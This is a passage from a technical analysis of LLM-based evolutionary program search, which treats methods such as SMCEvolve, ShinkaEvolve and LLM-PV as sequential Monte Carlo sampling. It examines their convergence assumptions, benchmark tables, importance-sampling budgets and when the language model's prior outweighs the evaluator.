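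The theorem assumes that successive targets are close together. The ESS rule aims to keep them close, but it estimates closeness from the current population, and a population of eight programs can give a bad estimate. In the circle-packing example, 43% of samples of eight from the prior contain only grids. The ESS of such a sample is 8, so with a target β of 20 the system would take the largest permitted step, 6.7. The ratio of ESS to population size is 1 for that sample, but the corresponding ratio for the whole prior is 0.68, well below the required 0.9. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that using the rule doesn't prove that successive targets are close enough, and they list this as a separate assumption.

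Mutation must also leave the target distribution of each stage unchanged. The full Metropolis–Hastings rule would ensure this, but SMCEvolve drops the prior and proposal ratios from it (see the previous section). The theorem therefore applies to an idealized version of the system.

The assumption that most affects the amount of computation needed is *uniform ergodicity*. It requires that, from any starting program, K edits bring the distribution to within a constant times ρ^K of the stage's target. Suppose that every program is either a grid or a hybrid, that the target puts nearly all its probability on hybrids, and that the model turns a grid into a hybrid once in 1,000 edits. Then 1 − ρ is about 0.001, and the bound grows by a factor of 1,000. The bound still depends on how hard it is to find a good program, through ρ, which Jiang and colleagues don't measure.

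Even if every assumption held, the theorem wouldn't directly bound the quality of the best program. At β = 10, hybrids make up 0.9% of the tilted distribution. A final population with no hybrids is off by only 0.009 on that share, so it satisfies a guarantee with ε = 0.05. At β = 30, hybrids make up 89%, and a guarantee with ε = 0.1 implies that at least 79% of the population are hybrids. The theorem is therefore informative about the best program only when p* gives it substantial probability, and a large ρ may then make the required budget very large.

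The populations in the experiments are also small for this guarantee. The theorem requires N to be at least of order ε⁻². Ignoring constants, a population of eight programs gives an ε of about 0.35, which is a large error for a quantity that ranges from −1 to 1.

The effect of β also depends on the units of fitness. Jiang and colleagues list a single target, β = 20, for all their tasks. On the mathematical problems, an improvement of 0.1 then multiplies a program's weight by 7.4. On the tasks that reward faster code, fitness is the speedup itself, so raising the speedup from 1 to 2 multiplies the weight by e²⁰, or almost 500 million. Unless the software rescales the scores, the final target is a moderate tilt on the mathematical problems and almost pure maximisation on the speed tasks. If speedups range from 1 to 46, βΔ_R is 900. The theorem's number of stages grows in proportion to βΔ_R,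 but the software stops after 15 stages.

### What the experiments show

Jiang and colleagues compared SMCEvolve with ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and ReEvo, an older system in which the model also reflects on earlier programs. The 35 tasks covered mathematical constructions, faster numerical code, formulas that fit data, and a training script for a small language model. All systems used the same pair of models, which was GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash on most tasks. Each reported result is the best of three runs. The competing systems had fixed limits of 200 calls for mathematics and the training script, 400 for formulas and 500 for faster code.

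SMCEvolve had the highest score on 30 of the 35 tasks. In the table, the first three scores are relative to AlphaEvolve's published result, and the last three are speedups over a reference program.

| Task | ReEvo | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | SMCEvolve | SMCEvolve's calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 21 circles in a rectangle | 0.9085 | 0.9514 | 0.9514 | 0.9993 | 192 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 0.1754 | 0.2530 | 0.7386 | 0.9005 | 144 |
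| Heilbronn triangle, 11 points | 0.6862 | 0.8736 | 0.9046 | 0.8966 | 192 |
| Convolution by Fourier transform | 1.08 | 1.62 | 1.98 | 19.90 | 320 |
| Real roots of a polynomial | 1.43 | 1.69 | 33.88 | 2.40 | 336 |
| Nearest positive semidefinite matrix | 1.05 | 0.98 | 34.51 | 45.82 | 416 |

The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. SMCEvolve lost narrowly on this problem and badly on polynomial roots (the `polynomial_real` task), where ShinkaEvolve's program was about 14 times as fast. Such large gaps suggest that a run either finds a particular trick or doesn't. Only the best of three runs is reported, with no measure of spread, so it is hard to know how often each system would find the trick.

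The smaller call counts are also less informative than they seem. The other systems ran until they had used their full budgets, so their totals don't show how early they found their best programs. On one task, a two-dimensional convolution, SMCEvolve made 480 calls, the maximum its settings allow, so that run probably ended because it hit the limit, not because β had reached its target.

Jiang and colleagues ran all their ablations on the circle-packing task, changing one component at a time and keeping the budget fixed. They again report the best of three runs.

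| Variant | Best score |
|---|---|
| Full system, N = 8, K = 2 | 0.9993 |
| Parents chosen uniformly | 0.9514 |
| Always the fittest parent | 0.9760 |
| Small edits only, no inspiration | 0.9379 |
| Small edits only, with inspiration | 0.9868 |
| Rewrites only, no inspiration | 0.9379 |
| Rewrites only, with inspiration | 0.9514 |
| All four prompts, equally often | 0.9929 |
| N = 4, K = 4 | 0.9379 |
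| N = 16, K = 1 | 0.9379 |

Four quite different variants scored exactly 0.9379. Two others scored 0.9514, as did OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. These searches apparently stopped at the same few arrangements of circles. If so, the score depends on whether one of three runs got past a common stopping point, and a single lucky run could change the ranking of the variants.

The results are encouraging as engineering. Selecting parents by fitness but not too greedily, and giving the model several ways to edit, seem to help, but nearly any account of evolutionary search would predict this. The ablations don't remove the acceptance step or replace the ESS rule with a fixed schedule, although these are the two parts that most distinguish SMCEvolve from ordinary evolution. Showing other programs to the model raised the score of small edits from 0.9379 to 0.9868, one of the largest effects. This component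 fits the theory poorly because it makes an edit depend on the whole history of the search.

None of the experiments compares the final population with p*. One could do this on a small problem by measuring the prior odds of two equally fit designs and checking whether they appear in the same ratio across the final populations of many runs.

### Are AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve special cases?

Jiang and colleagues say that both systems are special cases of SMCEvolve in which β is fixed, each parent produces one proposal, and every proposal is accepted. They add that this explains why the older systems work.

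As noted earlier, a fixed β would mean choosing parents uniformly, which neither system does. Automatic acceptance makes the mismatch worse, because fitness then has no direct effect on which programs survive. Fitness could still influence the search through the scores and inspiration programs in the prompt, but without them the population would drift towards the mutation prior π.

Even under a more charitable reading, where Δβ is constant instead of β, accepting every child removes the accept/reject step that was meant to preserve each stage's target. The older systems also add children to an archive, whereas SMCEvolve replaces its population at every stage.

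The theorem doesn't cover the supposed special case, K = 1, either. Jiang and colleagues exclude it in their appendix because one proposal per program is too few for adequate mixing. AlphaEvolve and SMCEvolve share a cycle of selection and mutation, and the sampling view is useful for comparing their parts, but SMCEvolve's convergence result doesn't explain AlphaEvolve's success.

### Other samplers over programs and hypotheses

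Several groups have built similar samplers for scientific models, where the evaluator measures how well a program explains data. In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) evolve simulators of kidneys and neurons. Their method, ModelSMC, weights each simulator by the estimated probability that it would produce the observed data. At each step, it copies some simulators unchanged and has a language model revise the others. The prior is defined only implicitly, by what the language model writes. Their consistency theorem applies to an idealised sampler whose proposals match the prior, and they acknowledge that the practical algorithm differs from that sampler.

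One test by Wahl and colleagues illustrates the difference between finding a good model and sampling correctly. They replaced the language model with random draws from a list of 20 candidates. The correct candidate soon dominated, but its share oscillated and never exceeded about 80%. Resampling raised the share, and random replacement lowered it until the next resampling. The share therefore depended on the settings of these two steps as well as on how strongly the data supported the candidate.

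The benefit of a population was also unclear. Wahl and colleagues compared ModelSMC with a version that repeatedly revises a single simulator. The single-simulator version had the better median score on all three tasks. On the neuron task, for example, it scored 243.3 against 256.0, where lower is better. Wahl and colleagues describe ModelSMC's performance as comparable to its competitors' and say its main advantage is that it returns a weighted set of explanations. That advantage depends on the weights being approximately right, which the scores don't measure.

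One version of Zhang and colleagues' Verbalized Particle Posterior maintains a population of plain-language rules. It starts with nearly equal weights, sharpens them during the run, and resamples when the effective sample size falls below half the population size. The language model makes cautious revisions to rules that fit better than the median and bolder ones to the rest. On the digit-sum task, this version reached 100% accuracy on every run. An unweighted vote among five independent searches averaged 67.2%, because the searches that had found wrong rules outvoted the others.

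Zhang and colleagues call their weighting "pragmatic" and don't present it as a formal sequential Monte Carlo method. They recompute each weight from the recent data instead of multiplying it by the change since the previous stage. A rule already copied for fitting well can therefore gain weight again from the same evidence. This double counting helps when one rule is clearly correct, but when several rules remain plausible, it can concentrate the population too heavily on some of them.

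*Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) makes a narrower claim. It states that a language model's mutation kernel is asymmetric and cannot be evaluated, so the standard corrections are unavailable. Its method uses selection and mutation only to assemble good candidates, then compares the final set from scratch. The resulting probabilities apply only to the programs in that set and are not presented as a posterior over all programs, though mutation still determines which programs are compared.

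Chan and Cotterell (2026) use open-weight models in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, so they can compute the density of the prior. Their system tries to identify an unknown Python function by asking for its output on well-chosen inputs. The prior is the model's distribution given the initial examples. When too few candidates remain consistent with the answers, the system draws new ones from a prompt q that also includes the new examples. It gives each consistent program x the weight p0(x)/q(x), which removes the advantage that the longer prompt gave it. The model writes each program from scratch instead of editing a parent, so the calculation needs no reverse mutation probability. However, this takes a lot of computation when good programs are rare.

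Even these weights are approximate, because the models reason in text before writing code, and Chan and Cotterell score only the code, ignoring the reasoning and the sampling temperature. In their tests, this worked about as well as weighting the complete replies exactly, and both methods needed significantly fewer examples than equal weights. The whole system was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language-model agent, although it did worse with one of the six models.

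A sampler can also apply the weights while the model is still generating text. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps a population of unfinished texts and repeatedly extends each by a few tokens. An added token can be removed in only one way, so the reverse step has probability one, and the model's token probabilities supply the rest of the weight calculation. But tilting by fitness also requires a score for unfinished text, and an unfinished program usually doesn't run. If only complete programs can be scored, the method reduces to drawing complete programs and reweighting them once.

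| Method | What it samples | Computes the prior's density? | Corrects for the proposer's preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Programs | No | No |
| Wahl and colleagues | Simulators | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Plain-language rules | No | No |
| *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* | Simulators | No | No, but limits its claim to the final set |
| Chan and Cotterell | Python functions | Yes, for the code alone | Approximately |
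| He and colleagues | Unfinished texts | Yes | Yes |

The prior can be poor even when its density is computed. Chan and Cotterell grouped programs that gave the same outputs and examined the groups to which the prior gave more than half the probability or the largest share. For every model, the leading group was correct far less often than its prior probability implied. As a result, their system often stopped early on a wrong function that no answer had yet ruled out. Better weights can't fix this, because they only make the sample follow the same overconfident prior more closely.

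## Calculating when the prior outweighs the evaluator

A bad prior does little lasting harm if fitness outweighs it. A search, or one feature of its results, is *prior-dominated* if the proposer's distribution mostly determines the outcome, so that a different evaluator would change little. This can happen because the tilted distribution p* itself favours programs the model is likely to write, or because the search never reaches the good programs that p* favours. The formulas below use p0. In a search that repeatedly edits its own programs, the mutation prior π replaces p0 to the extent that detailed balance holds.

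### Ties and unmeasured properties

Two equally fit programs have the same relative odds under p* as under the prior, at every β. As β grows without limit, p* becomes the prior restricted to the fittest programs. When programs differ only in ways the evaluator doesn't measure, the prior alone therefore determines their relative probability.

Suppose a user wants a faster routine for solving linear equations, and the evaluator measures speed on well-behaved inputs. Some inputs are nearly unsolvable, and a careful routine checks for them, which takes too little time to affect the score. The model writes a slow routine 98% of the time, a fast one without the check 1.8% of the time, and a fast one with the check 0.2% of the time. (These numbers are made up.)

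| | Speedup | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 98% | 47.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Fast, no check | 3 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 89.8% | 90% |
| Fast, with check | 3 | 0.2% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 10% |

Stronger selection makes a fast routine almost certain, but the odds against the routine including the check stay at nine to one. Those odds would change only if the evaluator included a nearly unsolvable input.

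More generally, p* is a product of two parts:

p*(x) = P*(r) · p0(x | R = r)

P*(r) is the total probability of fitness level r under p*, and the second factor is the prior among programs at that level. Fitness changes only the first factor, so all the divergence of p* from the prior comes from moving probability between fitness levels.

Selection can still make an unmeasured property more or less common if the property is correlated with fitness under the prior. If 30% of the slow routines had the check, but still only 10% of the fast ones, selection for speed would lower the overall share from about 30% to 10%. That 10% would still come from the prior, because it is the share of fast routines under the prior that have the check.

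Simulated evolution shows the same effect. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, studied biomorphs, the branching figures that a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins draws from nine whole-number genes. Some figures have far more gene combinations that produce them than others, so random mutation produces those figures more often. With all figures equally fit, a population of 2,000 contained about seven copies of one common figure per generation. A less common figure appeared about once in 28 generations, and a rare one twice in 100,000 generations. The large differences persisted when only tree-like figures could survive and all were equally fit, which corresponds to a prior restricted to the best candidates.

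Evidence from nature is harder to interpret. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that random sampling of RNA sequences, without selection, predicts remarkably well how often each folded shape occurs in nature. It attributes this to differences in how many sequences produce each shape, which span about ten orders of magnitude for sequences of length 20. Many shapes may work about equally well, so that selection doesn't change their proportions, or fitter shapes may exist but be too rare ever to have appeared. The frequencies alone can't distinguish these explanations.

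### When mediocre programs outnumber good ones

Adding up p* over all programs with fitness r gives

P*(r) = P0(r) exp(βr) / Z

where P0(r) is the prior probability of that level. Suppose half of what the model writes has fitness 0.6 and one program in a million has fitness 0.9. At β = 20, the target that Jiang and colleagues used, the fitness advantage multiplies the odds of the better level by e⁶, or about 400. The prior odds against it are 500,000 to one, so the mediocre level remains about 1,240 times as probable.

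The two levels are equally probable when β times the fitness difference equals the logarithm of the prior odds, which is the exchange rate d/β applied to whole levels. Here that happens at β = 43.7. The odds shift fairly abruptly, from nine to one against the better level at β = 36 to nine to one in its favour at β = 51. A designer who tests only β = 10 and β = 20 would see almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that selection doesn't work.

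The most probable program can be excellent even when a draw from p* is almost always mediocre. If the mediocre half of the prior consists of a billion equally likely programs, each has a probability of one in two billion. An excellent program with probability one in a million is 2,000 times more likely than any of them, even before tilting. Yet together the mediocre programs have nearly all the probability under p*.

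Fitness often takes many values, and a normal distribution is a convenient first approximation. If fitness under the prior has mean m and standard deviation σ, the logarithm of P*(r) is, up to a constant,

−(r − m)²/(2σ²) + βr = −(r − m − βσ²)²/(2σ²) + constant

This confirms the earlier formula for the rise in average fitness, βσ², and shows that the tilted distribution keeps the same width. Subtracting ln Z = βm + β²σ²/2 from β times the new mean gives the divergence, β²σ²/2 nats.

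The product βσ is the rise in average fitness in standard deviations, and half its square is the KL divergence from the prior in nats. With σ = 0.05 and β = 20, average fitness rises by one standard deviation, or 0.05, and the divergence is 0.5 nats. A rise of four standard deviations requires β = 80 and a divergence of 8 nats.

### How much tilt a budget allows

The tilted distribution may favour excellent programs and still be out of reach. Importance sampling draws a sample from one distribution and weights it to represent another. Choosing from a pool of N programs with probabilities proportional to exp(βR) does this, with p0 as the source and p* as the target. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the sample must contain roughly

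N ≈ exp(KL(p* ‖ p0))

programs, and that this number is both necessary and sufficient if ln[p*(x)/p0(x)] varies little among programs drawn from p*.

They also describe what happens with too few draws. If L is the divergence of p* from p0 and we take exp(L − t) draws, then with probability at least 1 − exp(−t/2), the weighted sample contains only programs whose log-ratio is at most L − t/2. The log-ratio rises with fitness, so the sample misses the fittest part of p*. For normally distributed fitness with βσ = 5, L is 12.5 nats and about 270,000 draws are needed. With 1,000 draws, there is at least a 94% chance that the sample contains nothing from the fittest 71% of p*.

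An older approach calculates the sample size from the variance of the weights. For normally distributed fitness, this gives about exp(β²σ²), the square of the number above. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that a few huge weights have less influence on the divergence because it averages the logarithms of the weights. The variance can be infinite even when the divergence is finite.

The condition about variation matters for program search, where one design may be far better than the rest. In the circle-packing example at β = 20, the divergence is 2.98 nats, which suggests that 20 draws are enough. But hybrids make up 26% of p*, and a sample of 20 has only a 0.2% chance of containing one. The log-ratio varies widely in this example, from −2.1 for grids to 1.9 for optimisers and 7.9 for hybrids. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that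 the exp(KL) threshold only summarises the theorem, which also includes a term for this variation.

Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate result for estimating the share of one class of outcomes, which replaces p* with p* restricted to that class. For hybrids, the restricted distribution is 9.21 nats from the prior, which corresponds to 10,000 draws. This is the average number needed to get the first hybrid, and a reliable estimate of their share takes several times more draws.

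One can also read the condition in reverse, as *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes, so that a fixed number of draws limits the divergence. For normally distributed fitness, setting β²σ²/2 equal to ln N gives a maximum useful β of √(2 ln N)/σ, and a maximum gain in average fitness of

σ√(2 ln N)

Raising β on the same pool mostly makes the search return the best program it has already drawn. The table compares this cap with the average fitness of the best of N draws, both in standard deviations above the prior mean.

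| N | Cap, √(2 ln N) | Average of the best draw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

The cap is slightly loose, because Beirami and colleagues proved a bound for best-of-N that is about one nat less than ln N. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives that bound with a short integral. If u is a candidate's rank under the prior, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1). The average logarithm of this density is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

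Going from 1,000 draws to a million raises the expected best score by only about 1.6 standard deviations. A proposer with the same spread but an average two standard deviations higher would do better with 1,000 draws than the original would with a million. In this sense, the prior dominates independent sampling even when the evaluator is perfect. But the normal approximation is least reliable in the upper tail, and a rare trick could score far above the cap.

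It may not be possible to tell from the pool's weights that the pool is too small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the usual variance estimate can signal convergence at a sample size that doesn't depend on the problem. They suggest instead measuring the heaviest draw's share of the total weight, averaging it over repeated samples, and accepting the sample size if the average is below, say, 0.01. But they give an example where this test fails too, because half the target's probability lies on one point that the sample almost never includes. The test can fail in the same way for a pool that contains no hybrids.

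### How many draws does it take to find one good program?

Someone who needs only one program doesn't need an accurate sample from p*. The relevant number is then p_ε, the probability that a fresh proposal has an error of at most ε. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, show that

k ≈ ln(2/δ) / p_ε

independent proposals are enough to include a good one with probability at least 1 − δ/2, when p_ε is small. The other δ/2 allows for an unlucky validation set. If 1% of proposals are good and δ is 0.05, k is about 370. They call 1/p_ε the *effective search size*. Blind enumeration of ten-character programs, by comparison, would have to cover about 10²¹ strings.

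The method, LLM-PV, prompts a language model with 100 labelled examples of an unknown rule to write up to five Python programs. It then keeps the program with the fewest errors on another 100 examples. The scores never go back to the model, so the method selects programs but doesn't evolve them. The table shows accuracy on new inputs, each 100 digits or bits long, where guessing gives 50%.

| Proposer | Parity of all bits | Parity of 10 hidden bits | Primality | SHA-256 labels |
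|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 50.4 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 100 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, no tools | 100 | 50.4 | 52.9 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, with tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, with tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50.3 |

The selection rule is the same in every row, so the differences come from the proposer. By the formula, five draws reliably suffice (δ = 0.05) only if at least 52% of proposals are good. Consistent success with five draws across tasks therefore suggests that the better proposers often write correct programs. In the last column, the labels come from a standard cryptographic hash function. A correct program would have passed the validation test immediately, but no model found one.

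The comparison slightly overstates the role of the prior, if "prior" means only what the model learned in training. A model with tools can run code on the training examples before it answers, so its proposal may itself be the result of a search. Only the resulting distribution of proposals matters for the outer search, but the better result may come partly from this extra computation.

### Why stepwise search can be much cheaper

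Drawing whole programs takes many samples because each draw has to get many things right at once. Suppose a program has 100 independent design choices, and the model makes each one well half the time. If p* makes each one well 70% of the time, the divergence is 0.082 nats per choice, or 8.2 nats in total, and the sample size is about 3,700. The exponent grows in proportion to the number of choices, so with 200 choices the sample size is about 14 million.

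A search that can keep each good choice as it appears avoids this multiplication. If a path to a good program has ℓ improvements and an edit makes the next one with probability q, the average number of edits is

ℓ/q, compared with 1/q^ℓ for making all the improvements in one edit.

If each improvement has a 5% chance and is kept once found, ten improvements take 200 edits, instead of about ten trillion if all ten must appear at once. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with Dawkins's example of a monkey typing a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. With 27 keys, typing the whole line by chance takes about 10⁴⁰ attempts, but if each correct letter stays in place, it takes about 750 keystrokes.

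*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves a similar result for generated text. Approximating the tilted distribution over a block of symbols takes exponentially more samples than tilting one symbol at a time, but the second method needs a score after every symbol. Evolutionary search has an advantage here because each edit normally produces a complete program that the evaluator can run.

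Raising β in stages has the same benefit. For normally distributed fitness, a direct tilt with βσ = 6 has a divergence of 18 nats and needs about 66 million draws. In twelve equal stages, each new target is only 0.125 nats from the last. But this benefit depends on mutation supplying new programs at every stage. Without mutation, the final population consists of copies of the first N draws, and the cap for independent draws still applies. In the complexity theorem for sequential Monte Carlo, the mixing rate ρ represents this dependence.

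### When good programs are isolated

Stepwise search needs intermediate programs that score at least as well as their parents. If the path to a better design first lowers fitness by D, the fitness-only rule makes the wait to reach that design exp(βD) times longer, or about 400 times at β = 20 and D = 0.3. Raising β lengthens this wait even though it increases the better design's share of the ideal target p*.

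Edits that leave fitness unchanged can help. Martin and colleagues traced a path from a dot to a beetle-shaped biomorph and found that allowing these neutral mutations reduces the number of visible changes needed, so there are fewer steps where fitness might have to fall. In program search, reorganising code without changing its score could likewise make a later improvement easier. A rule that accepts only strictly better children rejects these edits.

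Even without a drop in fitness, a common improvement can take over before a rarer, larger one appears. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, studied this effect in simulated RNA evolution. Let φ be the probability that a mutation of the current type produces a particular new type. If the population makes M mutations per generation, the median time until the new type first appears is

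ln 2 / (Mφ) generations,

provided that the population is varied enough to sample all the current type's possible mutations. The new type's fitness doesn't enter the formula, because selection can't favour something that doesn't exist yet.

In one experiment, Schaper and Louis let a population of 1,000 RNA molecules evolve from a starting shape towards either of two fitter shapes. Mutation produced the first with probability 0.067 and the second, which was fitter, with probability 0.0015. No single mutation turned either of these two shapes into the other. The first shape usually took over, even when the second was much fitter.

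In a program search that keeps every improvement, these two probabilities mean that the common improvement would arrive first about 98% of the time, however large the rarer one is. If the search has discarded the original parent and no edit leads directly from the common design to the rarer one, it is stuck. An archive that still uses the old parent gives the rarer design more chances to appear.

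Martin and colleagues found a similar result for biomorphs in 1,000 runs at each of several fitness settings. The fitter figure was roughly fifty times less likely to arise by mutation than the less fit one, and it seldom appeared before another figure took over. They note that even infinite fitness would not have made it appear sooner.

In Schaper and Louis's larger simulation, of RNA 20 letters long, the most common shapes appeared after about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42% of the shapes that a single mutation could reach had still not appeared. Many other shapes, including some that are common among random sequences, could not be reached from the starting shape by any single mutation. The same could happen in program search, where a design that the model often writes from scratch may be almost impossible to reach by editing a particular parent.

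The analogy is limited because a language model can rewrite a program completely, while biological mutations change a few letters at random. If a fraction f of proposals ignore the parent and follow p0, the search needs on average at most 1/(f·p_good) proposals to find a design with prior probability p_good. If half the proposals are written from scratch, finding a hybrid takes at most 20,000 proposals on average. Stepwise search then doesn't help find an isolated design, but proposals written from scratch can still reach it. This bound isn't guaranteed when the prompt shows the model the parent and asks for a rewrite.

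Schaper and Louis distinguish this effect, in which common types can win because rare ones haven't appeared yet, from free fitness, the population-genetics counterpart of tilting. Free fitness describes a population that has had time to balance mutation and selection. Both effects favour what the proposer often writes, but more time can remove only the one caused by rare types not having appeared.

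### Flat and noisy evaluators

An evaluator that barely separates candidates leaves the prior almost unchanged. With σ = 0.005 and β = 20, βσ is 0.1, so average fitness rises by a tenth of a standard deviation and p* is 0.005 nats from the prior. A pass-or-fail test that every program in the population fails has no effect, and the search drifts towards π.

Scores can also be flat where guidance is needed. In Singhal and colleagues' task with 10 hidden bits, a program that finds nine of the ten predicts no better than chance, so partial success doesn't point to the right set among about 17 trillion possibilities. Their genetic-algorithm baseline scored 54% on this task, compared with 87% on recognising palindromes, where checking only some of the digits rules out many wrong answers.

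Noise has a less obvious effect. Suppose the evaluator returns R plus random noise with standard deviation τ, and both are normally distributed across candidates. Weighting by the exponential of the noisy score still raises average true fitness by βσ², as if there were no noise. But the divergence rises to β²(σ² + τ²)/2, because the weights also favour lucky draws. With N independent draws, the cap on the true gain falls to

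σ√(2 ln N) · σ/√(σ² + τ²)

If the noise is as large as the real variation, the cap on the gain in true fitness from 1,000 draws falls from 3.7 to 2.6 standard deviations. The selected programs' scores can still rise by up to 5.3, but half of that is luck. Noise doesn't change β under exponential weighting, but it makes the tilt harder to reach. In Li's pairwise comparisons, the noise determines β.

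Errors that are the same every time a program runs are more dangerous, because repeating the test doesn't average them out. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which best-of-N picks an overrated answer. Once the N draws include that answer, the average shortfall in true reward is at least √(Nε²/32), where ε measures the typical error of the scores. With ε = 0.01, this is 0.06 for 1,000 draws and 0.5 for 80,000. In this worst case, the shortfall comes from the evaluator, which outweighs the prior and overrates the answer.

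### A checklist

The conditions below distinguish an ideal target that favours the prior's choices from a search that falls short of the target. In the second row, "low" and "high" are two fitness levels, and ΔR is the difference between them. "Edits" is the total number of edits made from the current type.

| Condition | The prior dominates if | Where the problem lies | Would more search at the same β help? |
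|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fitness | R(x) = R(y) | Target | No |
| Many mediocre programs | βΔR < ln[P0(low)/P0(high)] | Target | Only to find a single good program |
| Flat scores | βσ is far below 1 | Target | Only to find a single good program |
| Too few independent draws | N·p_good is below about 1 | Finite search | Yes, but the gain may grow slowly |
| Isolated programs | Edits × φ is below about 1 | Finite search | Yes, unless φ is zero |
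| Random noise | τ is larger than σ | Finite search | Yes, as is repeating the tests |

Scoring a few hundred programs sampled with only the task description as the prompt gives rough estimates of σ and of the prior probabilities of common fitness levels, but not of rare ones. If none of 300 programs reaches a given score, the prior probability of reaching it could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

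All six conditions matter to someone who uses the whole final population, for example to see the range of possible designs. Equal fitness also matters to someone who keeps only the highest-scoring program, because even an unlimited search would return the fast routine without its safety check nine times out of ten.

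## Testing in real runs whether the prior or the evaluator decides the outcome

The calculations above need quantities a designer rarely knows for a real search, such as the prior probability of a good program or the chance that an edit finds one. An experiment can test more directly whether the prior or the evaluator decides the outcome, by changing one part of the search, keeping the rest fixed, and checking whether the result changes. Five such tests are practical, and researchers have run parts of most of them.

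| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Sign that the prior dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove selection | Parents no longer depend on fitness | Model, task description, evaluator, cost | Final scores hardly fall |
| Swap the proposer | The language model | Evaluator, selection rule, starting programs, number of proposals | Each model ends with the designs it tends to write anyway |
| Examine the edits | Nothing during the run | Everything | Winning programs come from the same mix of edits as losing ones |
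| Scramble fitness or disguise the task | Scores lose their meaning, or the right answer becomes unfamiliar | Model, selection rule, budget | Scrambling does no harm, or the disguise ruins the search |
| Swap the evaluator | The evaluator | Model, prompt, selection rule, budget | The same programs win |

Every test needs several runs per condition, because two runs of one search can differ as much as two methods do.

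### Removing selection at equal cost

An evolutionary search uses fitness scores to choose parents, to pick the final program, and often as information in the model's prompt. A clean test would remove only the first use by choosing parents at random from all working programs. Most published comparisons remove more, using a baseline of programs sampled independently without parents. Each method should have the same budget in money, because including parent programs makes a prompt longer and more expensive.

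Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two methods that never select parents by fitness: independent sampling and *sequential conditioned sampling*. The second method generates 20 programs, and three chosen at random from those that ran are added, with their scores, to the prompt for the next 20. After ten such generations, it starts over without the earlier programs. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and a prompt with little expert advice. The AlphaEvolve column gives published results, which probably took a much larger budget.

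| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
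| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Largest-to-smallest distance ratio | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling's four successes against ShinkaEvolve, mentioned earlier, were two wins and two ties. Sequential sampling had four wins and two ties. Some margins are tiny, so a second ShinkaEvolve run per problem could reverse several of these results. The two simple methods also used only Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose candidates, while ShinkaEvolve mixed it with two cheaper Gemini models. The experiment therefore compares whole systems fairly at equal cost, but it tests the effect of selection less cleanly.

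Gideoni and colleagues found similar results outside mathematics. With 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. In machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions, in six of ten, but independent sampling did so in only two. Showing the model earlier programs may help in these competitions even when the programs weren't selected for fitness.

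They also searched for procedures that combine several language-model calls to answer competition mathematics questions. The evaluator scored each procedure on only 90 answers, so luck strongly affected which one looked best. The procedures found by every search method lost more than 10% in accuracy on new questions, and a hand-written majority vote beat them all. After ten repeated evaluations, the estimated chance that ShinkaEvolve's procedure would beat the one from independent sampling was 0.49.

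A change in the prior can easily be mistaken for a better search method. In the earlier comparison of prompts, expert hints raised ShinkaEvolve's success on circle packing from one of three runs to all three. This could be chance, because if the hints made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, those four would include all three hinted runs 20% of the time. But when Gideoni and colleagues gave the same hints to the simple methods, both scores fell, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. They suspect that the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes. A comparison should therefore use the same prompt for every method, though even a shared prompt can suit one method better than another.

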